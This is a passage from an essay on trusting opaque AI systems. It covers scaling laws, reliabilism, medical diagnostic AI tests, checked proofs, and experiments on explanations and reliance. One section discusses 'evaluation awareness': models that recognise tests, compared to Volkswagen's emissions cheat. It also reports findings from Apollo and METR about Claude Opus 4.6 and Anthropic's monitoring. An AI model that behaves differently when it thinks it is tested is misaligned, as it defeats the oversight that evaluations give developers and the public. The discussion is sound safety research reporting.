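Fourteen researchers are more hopeful. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory is already emerging and will resemble physics more than classical statistics. They call it "learning mechanics" and offer five lines of evidence:

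- Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they remove the nonlinear steps, for instance, they can show that a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and ordinary networks often behave similarly.
- Some networks become easier to analyse as they approach infinite size. Depending on the scale of the starting weights, an extremely wide network either learns new internal features or barely changes the ones it started with.
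- A few overall measurements follow simple equations, even though billions of weights affect them.
- Theorists can now explain some settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. With the right scaling, engineers can choose the size of the training steps on a small network and use the same value on a large one.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise.

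The best-known equations are scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. For a language model, the error is usually a "loss" that is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. If data and computing power are not in short supply, the law for size has this form:

loss = k ÷ Nᵃ

N is the number of weights, and researchers estimate k and a from experiments. Suppose a company trains three small models and gets a loss of 4.00 with one million weights, 3.18 with ten million and 2.52 with 100 million. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by about 0.79, which is 10 to the power of −0.1, so a is about 0.1. The company can predict the loss of a model with ten billion weights before paying to train it. Going from one million weights to ten billion takes four tenfold increases, so the loss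 should be 4.00 × 0.79⁴, or about 1.6. Halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as many weights.

The numbers here are invented, but real scaling laws have been accurate enough to guide how companies divide their computing budgets. They still describe a pattern more than they explain it. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows this kind of curve or can reliably calculate the exponent a in advance for realistic networks. They compare the laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used before anyone could derive them from deeper principles.

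Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Researchers know the equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step, which is more than biologists can do with a brain, but a network has a great many interacting parts. This complexity is what makes the network opaque, so the two aren't really alternatives. Still, their point gives some grounds for hope, because the gas laws predict the pressure of a litre of air even though the air is also far too complex for anyone to follow.

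Sceptics reply that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that the most revealing networks are only a few years old, and that experiments on them are cheap and easy to repeat. Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They reply in part that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read for themselves. They also accept that their mechanics would be too low-level to explain what a network's internal features mean, and leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a trained network.

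### From theory to a single decision

Simon and colleagues aim for learning mechanics to predict average behaviour accurately. By design, it shares a limitation with the gas laws, which predict the pressure of the air but not where any one molecule will go. The classical theory was also about averages, since its central quantity, the true risk, is the probability that a model gets a randomly chosen case wrong.

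A model's overall accuracy can differ from its accuracy for a particular patient. The hospital network described at the start read 95% of scans correctly from the main machine and 70% from the portable one. If the hospital uses the two machines equally, a perfect theory would predict an overall accuracy of 82.5%, but that figure would be too low for every patient scanned on the main machine and too high for everyone else. The hospital could calculate a separate figure for each machine, and then for each age group on each machine, but the groups would become too small to give reliable figures long before they narrowed to one person.

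Averages can still justify a decision about one person. A patient can reasonably take a drug because of its average results in a trial if nobody knows of anything that sets the patient apart from the participants. However, the averages in classical theory hold only if new cases come from the same source as the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this assumption is substantial but not at issue in the puzzle about generalisation. Even a complete solution to the puzzle would not have revealed the danger to the patients with asthma, because that danger came from changing how doctors treated them.

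A theory of explanation comes closer, since it can deal with one output at a time. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. We can explain why the mammogram network called a particular image dense by listing the weights and the pixels, and why it is usually right by describing its training and data. Neither explanation shows that the network was right about this image, and we could deduce a wrong output from the weights and pixels just as well.

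An explanation supports trust in a single output only if somebody can judge whether the reason it gives is good. Haufe and colleagues suggest that a radiologist would probably trust a diagnosis of cancer more if she learned that it rested on a patch of tissue she had already identified as cancerous. But she needs the network least in such cases. If the explanation points to tissue that looks healthy to her, the network may have made a mistake, or it may have found a pattern that radiologists don't know about. With a theory of explanation, she could be sure that the network relied on that tissue, but she would need medical evidence to find out whether it was right to do so.

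The lack of a theory is a good reason not to trust a network based on its explanations alone. It is a weaker reason not to trust the network at all, since people can have evidence that something works before anyone knows why. Simon and colleagues note that engineers built steam engines before there was a science of thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before there was a mature theory of flight. An early passenger could still have judged an aeroplane's safety by asking how many flights it had made and how many had ended safely.

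## The argument that tested reliability is enough for trust

A passenger who judges an aeroplane by its safety record is following a principle that philosophers call reliabilism. Alvin Goldman gave the best-known version in 1979, arguing that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On this view, people were justified in believing their eyes before anybody knew how eyes work. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the principle to scientific computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and called their version computational reliabilism. They considered these simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step, but argued that a person can still be justified in believing the results if the process that produced them is reliable.

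Goldman's simple version has a well-known difficulty. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. His belief comes from a reliable process, yet he seems irrational to hold it. A doctor who followed an accurate network without knowing anything about its record would be in the same position. Durán and Formanek avoid this by asking for evidence of reliability, which can come from four places:

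- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program carries out its calculations correctly, and validation compares its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when people vary the model or its assumptions.
- The history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- The knowledge of the experts who build and assess the system.

Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Some of the evidence it calls for is harder to get in medical AI. Experts can check a weather simulation's equations against known physics, but nobody wrote the rules inside a network. Verification also adds little, because hardly anyone doubts that the computer multiplies the weights correctly. Most of the evidence that a network is reliable therefore has to come from validation, robustness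 and experience of use.

Even so, under reliabilism a high score alone does not justify trust. The X-ray network that scored 0.931 at the hospitals that supplied its training data did much worse when researchers tested it at other hospitals. A reliabilist would have had no more reason to trust it than someone who wanted to see its reasoning.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments doctors cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can say why. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his examples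 before criticising his conclusion.

Sensible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. But in a randomised trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

Suppose an opaque model diagnoses 90% of a hospital's patients correctly and a readable one 86%. If the hospital sees 10,000 patients and always follows the model, choosing the readable one means 400 more wrong diagnoses. London says "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets that harm.

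The comparison with drugs has limits. Aspirin is the same molecule it was decades ago, but a developer may replace a model several times a year, and the old version's record may not apply to the new one. Drug trials also usually measure what happens to patients, while most tests of medical AI measure whether its answers match known diagnoses.

Even a treatment with a long record of use can have an undiscovered danger. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. But the researchers found the link without knowing how aspirin might cause the syndrome. They gathered better evidence by comparing children who had the syndrome with similar children who didn't.

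### Are people any easier to inspect?

Another argument is that people demand more of machines than of each other. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues asked in 2019 whether there is a double standard. Hatherley and colleagues quote a passage in which they observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. A radiologist may correctly identify a tumour but be mistaken in thinking that its ragged edge persuaded her. If hospitals accept her judgment because of her training and record, it seems unfair to reject a network with a better record because nobody can follow its reasoning.

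This comparison is a good argument against banning opaque systems altogether, but it doesn't show that opacity has no drawbacks. Hatherley and colleagues accept the comparison and still maintain that interpretable systems have advantages of their own.

There are also reasons to treat networks and people differently. People know a lot about how other people go wrong. A tired radiologist misses things, and her colleagues can allow for that, but a network may fail because of a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, which no radiologist would. A network used in 500 hospitals also repeats the same mistake in all of them, while a radiologist with a blind spot endangers only her own patients. These differences are mainly reasons to test a network more thoroughly than a person, and on more unusual cases, but they don't make inspection essential.

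### A diagnostic system and its test record

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study meant to build trust through tested reliability. The company's researchers compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to diagnose patients, and published the results in *Science* in October.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with a description of two or three sentences, for example of a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis.

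A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If either orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was a mistake. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, which means the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

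MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The researchers set aside the 56 newest cases while developing the system, partly to check that it was not just recalling cases from its training data.

Using AI models to run and mark the test could have distorted the results, so Nori and colleagues had doctors check the models' output. The doctors flagged eight of 508 Gatekeeper replies as possibly inappropriate, but decided that none had given away the diagnosis. They disagreed with the Judge's marking of five of 112 diagnoses, four of which they thought had been marked too strictly.

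EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results from *Science*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly. Doctors diagnosed 22% correctly from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

This is a large lead, and measuring it did not require knowing how the system reached its diagnoses. But its size depends on the conditions. The 2025 version reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors (80% against 20%). When the doctors could look things up, as they would at work, the ratio fell to about 2.3. The doctors also worked alone, although a hospital would probably send such puzzling cases to specialists. And a medical journal chooses cases because they are unusual, so a system that suspects rare diseases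 may do better on them than in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases reduce that worry somewhat.

By the standards of computational reliabilism, the study provides good validation but no history of use. It also provides some evidence of robustness, since in the 2025 version the same method raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently. Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly identified lupus as a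 possible cause of a patient's heart inflammation.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A test record gives an average, so a patient still doesn't know whether her case is among the 17% that the system gets wrong. In mathematics, people can sometimes remove that doubt by checking the output.

If an opaque program reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can confirm it by hand without knowing anything about the program. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, allows the same kind of check for whole theorems. The author writes each step in a formal notation, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

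Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, including one problem that only five human contestants solved. AI systems have since proved much harder results, including answers to open research questions. Readers don't have to trust the model that wrote a Lean proof. Even if the model failed 999 times in 1,000, the one proof that passed Lean's check would be as certain as one written by a careful mathematician.

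Readers have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine, and they have to be sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. So "a − b + b = a", which looks true, is false when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side comes to 3. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistake in translation could have led to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A checked proof may also leave a mathematician with no idea why the theorem is true, which is a loss but gives her no reason to doubt the theorem.

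This is the strongest case for trusting a model without inspecting it, but it covers only tasks where people can state exactly what a correct answer is and check it easily. A doctor can't check a diagnosis against axioms. She may have to order a biopsy or wait to see how the patient responds, and if a quick and certain test for the disease existed, she would have little use for the AI.

### Certifying performance instead of explaining it

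Afroogh and colleagues, 49 researchers who want to move beyond explainable AI, mainly propose that experts test systems systematically where nobody can prove an answer correct. The group includes Haufe and Karimi, whose criticisms of the field point towards better explanations. It cites a review of 34 explainable systems, which found that most gave users shallow explanations and few let users interact with the system, although interaction seemed to help understanding most.

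Their programme has four parts. The most important is verification. Qualified experts in a field would agree on protocols for testing an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and would certify its performance. They also want systems designed for particular groups of users and firmer scientific foundations for AI. They would keep research into how models work, but only as technical analysis for specialists that makes no claims about the world outside the model.

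The proposal depends on unusual definitions. Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence, which may come from familiarity alone, and reliance as practical dependence on a system because it performs consistently. Certification is meant to support reliance in this sense. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, it would support extrinsic trust.

A certificate for one version of a model in one kind of hospital could be useful, as a drug's approval for one disease is, but a certificate for "diagnosis" in general would be close to meaningless. Another problem is that testing against established knowledge would count a correct discovery as a mistake.

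### From accurate answers to healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be a lethal prejudice. A diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Studies of "algorithm aversion" find that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it do well, especially if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque.

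This could reverse the earlier comparison. Suppose doctors at that hospital are right 80% of the time on their own, and they follow the opaque model for a random 40% of patients and the readable one for a random 90%.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Share of advice followed | Correct diagnoses per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 90% | 40% | 8,400 |
| Readable | 86% | 90% | 8,540 |

The less accurate model now leads to 140 more correct diagnoses. The figures are invented, and a hospital could also try to close the gap by showing its doctors the opaque model's record. But the example shows that a more accurate model can benefit patients less.

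Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews with pathologists, some of whom wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves, not to give a verdict. One said such a tool "doesn't have to be very accurate".

In 2023, there was little evidence that even very accurate medical AI made patients healthier. Researchers have since begun to test doctors and AI together. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. Finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, but the trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together without anyone having to explain the AI.

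A reliabilist would answer Hatherley and colleagues that if the process that matters is a doctor working with a model, then researchers should test that process. A readable model may well get better results in those tests, and the hospital should then buy it for that reason. On this view, an explanation has no value in medicine beyond the results it brings.

### How far a record reaches

Reliability always belongs to a process under certain conditions, and people have to decide which conditions count. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The hospital's neural network described at the start was much less accurate on scans from the portable machine. A patient scanned on that machine could describe the process as "the network reading scans" or as "the network reading portable scans", and the network is less reliable under the second description. The second description is clearly better,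 but people know this only because somebody noticed that the machine matters. If nobody has recorded the important difference, the hospital can't calculate reliability for the narrower process.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, however well researchers choose the cases. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be able to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the testers need enough clean tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

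(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

About 3,000 tests without a failure can rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests, and developers may have to start again when they change the model. Three thousand tests may be plenty for a model that reads scans, but the number needed soon becomes impractical for a system that could cause a disaster by failing once.

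Those tests must also resemble the cases the system will meet in use. In the pneumonia project, the model's accuracy depended on the care patients were already receiving, and acting on its predictions would have changed that care. Hospitals can limit this problem by introducing a system slowly and continuing to measure its errors, but the first patients bear the risk while that evidence is collected.

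### Reasons owed to the person affected

Suppose a bank's network correctly predicted, for 95% of a million past loans, whether the borrower would default. If the bank tells a refused applicant this, that gives her nothing to dispute. If a clerk had typed an extra zero in her debts, the network's record wouldn't help her find the error. But if the bank had said it refused her because she owed $400,000, she would have spotted the mistake at once.

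Knowing the reasons for a decision helps people catch errors, but many people think the person affected is entitled to those reasons even if they would never change the decision. On this view, someone with power over another person's life should be able to defend how they use it. A court that convicted people by a secret method would be unjust, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than other courts.

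Durán and Jongsma accept part of this argument. They argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result, but not, on its own, in acting on it. A network may correctly predict that an operation offers the longest life expectancy, but the patient may prefer a shorter life without surgery.

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which tells people why a system reached a decision, from a justification, which tells them why the decision is a good one. An exact trace of the network's calculation would explain the bank's decision without justifying it, so it may not be what the bank owes the applicant. The bank could also write a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with how the network decided, but that would be a kind of deception. The applicant needs a good reason that also played a part in the decision, and a record of accuracy cannot provide one.

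The case for relying on tests is stronger for a medical scan, where the patient mainly wants the right answer, than for a decision about a loan or a prison sentence. Deciding who gets a donated kidney is one of the hard cases in between.

### Models that recognise tests

Relying on a test means assuming that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this assumption by detecting the official emissions test and reducing pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, because more laboratory tests of the same kind would have kept showing low emissions.

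Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. A language model may come to behave similarly without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

This is a particular problem for tests of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic gave the testing company Apollo Research access to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's published account of the result. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model often stated that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment either way without substantial further experiments. METR,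 a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, just as a careful driver may notice a speed camera and not change speed. But if a model can recognise tests, the calculation about rare failures is less reassuring than it seemed. Three thousand tests without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate only in situations the model takes for tests, and the rate in other situations could be higher.

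In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic relied on more than such tests. It argued that its models were unlikely to be very capable of covert action, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the second claim, it cited its tests of the models, its experience with earlier ones and experiments with deliberately harmful training. It added that monitoring and restrictions on what the models can do would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes.

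In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

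The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their verdict gives people some reason to rely on these particular models, but it will not apply to more capable ones. If a later model could cause a catastrophe, its developer would need evidence that the model would not do so, and good test results would be weak evidence if the model could tell when it was being tested.

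## Do explanations make people trust the right outputs?

When tests leave doubts about a model, explanations might make people more willing to depend on it and help them tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. People who blame opacity for the lack of trust usually hope for both effects. Experiments weakly support the first, and support the second only under certain conditions.

### Explanations and stated trust

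*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 90 papers. A search of work from 2017 to 2024 returned 1,305 papers, and these 90 reported suitable statistics. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. Here that is 0.196² = 0.038, so about 4% of the variation in trust goes with variation in explainability. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a person who rates a system above average for explainability has about a 56% chance of also being above average in trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

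The narrow confidence interval describes only the average across studies. Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting. One factor is what people already know. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) tested explanations in an app that suggests diagnoses and found that they made little difference to trust when people were already familiar with the disease.

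Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. People who like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly, which would make the two ratings correlated even if neither affects the other. Atf and Lewis also report the correlation as 0.194 in places, with a slightly different interval, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether people trust the right outputs. To find out, researchers have to observe what people do both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

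### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

A loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of an AI that predicts whether each borrower will repay. The AI is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. Each prediction is a yes or a no, so the officer reaches the right answer by following the AI when it is right or overriding it when it is wrong. In each cell of this table, the first number is without explanations and the second is with them:

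| | Officer follows the AI | Officer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 60 → 66 | 20 → 14 |
| AI is wrong | 6 → 16 | 14 → 4 |

The explanations lead the officer to follow the AI 82 times instead of 66, accepting six more right answers and ten more wrong ones. The number of correct decisions therefore falls from 60 + 14 = 74 to 66 + 4 = 70, even though the officer would probably report more trust in the AI on a questionnaire.

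The numbers are invented, but they show why researchers need all four cells. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the example, over-reliance rises from 6 cases to 16 while under-reliance falls from 20 to 14. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The researchers tried various ways of improving it, including explanations. Seven studies found that it improved, five found that it got worse, and six found no clear effect.

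The same explanations would look helpful with a better AI. If the AI were right about 95 applications and the officer followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, correct decisions would rise from about 75 to about 79. The officer would be no better at spotting mistakes but would have fewer to accept, and would do better still by always following the AI. An experiment in which explanations improve accuracy may therefore show only that the explanations are persuasive.

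### Transparent models and their mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them after seeing the results. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which adds up weighted features. This model is far simpler than a deep network and is the kind Rudin recommends.

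In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments. Four groups had a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. All four groups saw the same predictions. A fifth group had no model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

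People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so transparency improved their understanding. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the opaque eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. For the other apartment, which had two bathrooms and one bedroom, the transparent models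 made no significant difference to how closely people followed the prediction.

The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. For them, the transparent model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. The disadvantage had also seemed to shrink in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model.

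This seriously weakens the idea that a readable model is enough to help its users catch mistakes. It matters less for Caruana's pneumonia model, because experts could study its graphs at leisure before any doctor used it on a patient, whereas the apartment hunters were members of the public who had to check a formula and price a home at the same time.

### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that explanations had improved accuracy mainly in studies where the AI was much better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The people would have done best by always agreeing with the AI, so simply persuading them to agree more often would have improved their results.

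To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Many failed the screening, which left about 100 in each group. The AI was a 2019-era language model, much weaker than today's. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer.

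On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88%. That difference is too small to count as a loss, but the explanation clearly didn't help. The results were similar for the book reviews and the law questions.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out in the averages. For the law questions, a researcher had written an argument for each possible answer, drawing on a test preparation book for the correct ones. These arguments had no connection with how the model chose its answers, so they tested whether explanations persuade people, not whether they give people insight into the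 model.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation were about five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and may have learned to be more careful. They also tried giving arguments for two answers when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with it in those cases but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

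### People and AI working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance by Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

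Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly changed these results. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

Two tasks from a single study illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
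|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a real review from a fake one has little basis for overruling it. If this is right, an explanation has to give such a person some of the ability they lack in order to help them, but most explanations only describe what the AI did.

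These experiments used earlier systems. The same team has since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe its results for generative AI, such as chatbots. By October it covered 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most researchers did not test the AI alone.

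In the newer experiments, unlike in earlier ones, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it comes from comparing different experiments, which may differ in other ways, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so explanations that simply persuaded people to follow a superior AI would produce the same gain.

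### Does it matter what the explanation says?

Medical researchers give some patients a placebo to learn whether a drug's ingredients make a difference. The equivalent for explanations is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no useful content, such as "The program recommends this move because its calculations favour it."

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with placebic ones, which contain no real information, for people solving chess puzzles. People who received useful explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles, but the two groups were about equally satisfied and rated the explanations as about equally good. Placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation. However, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up, cites an earlier study in which placebic explanations led people to misplace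 their trust.

Even an explanation with plenty of content can mislead. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which information a model should use to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted it to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and missed court dates.

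Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
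| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only jail and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 10% and 70% or more is too large to dismiss. The explanations could mislead because other features were correlated with race and gender. Rules based on these correlated features could match nearly all of the model's outputs without reflecting how it produced them.

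The students refused to trust the model whenever they could see that it used race and gender, but they could not tell when an explanation had left this out. Six other students could question the explanation system, for example about how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of explanations more precisely. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlight on each chart marked the part that had supposedly determined the class. It overlapped with the part that actually determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 charts, seeing the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for another 20.

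Participants predicted the AI's answers less accurately when the highlights were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, and did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The researchers could not tell whether accuracy differed between 85% and 100%. Small improvements in an explanation's correctness, which developers often compete over, may therefore do little for its readers. Even with perfectly correct highlights, only some participants predicted the AI's answers much better than chance.

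Baer and colleagues measured understanding, not trust, and also asked participants to rate their own experience. The ratings matched how well people had predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. With faulty explanations, people who had understood the AI did not reliably give higher ratings than people who had not. A questionnaire is therefore least useful when explanations are faulty, which is when a hospital would most need to know that something was wrong.

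### When the AI writes its own explanation

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models led people to rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources made people rely less on the incorrect ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that sources helped people rely appropriately on the correct answers.

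In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) examined explanations and evidence together. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A fairly small language model classified each claim as true or false and reported a level of certainty. It was wrong about half of the claims. Participants could use the model's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research, and all of them could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

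One group received a written explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third received no real explanation.

| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

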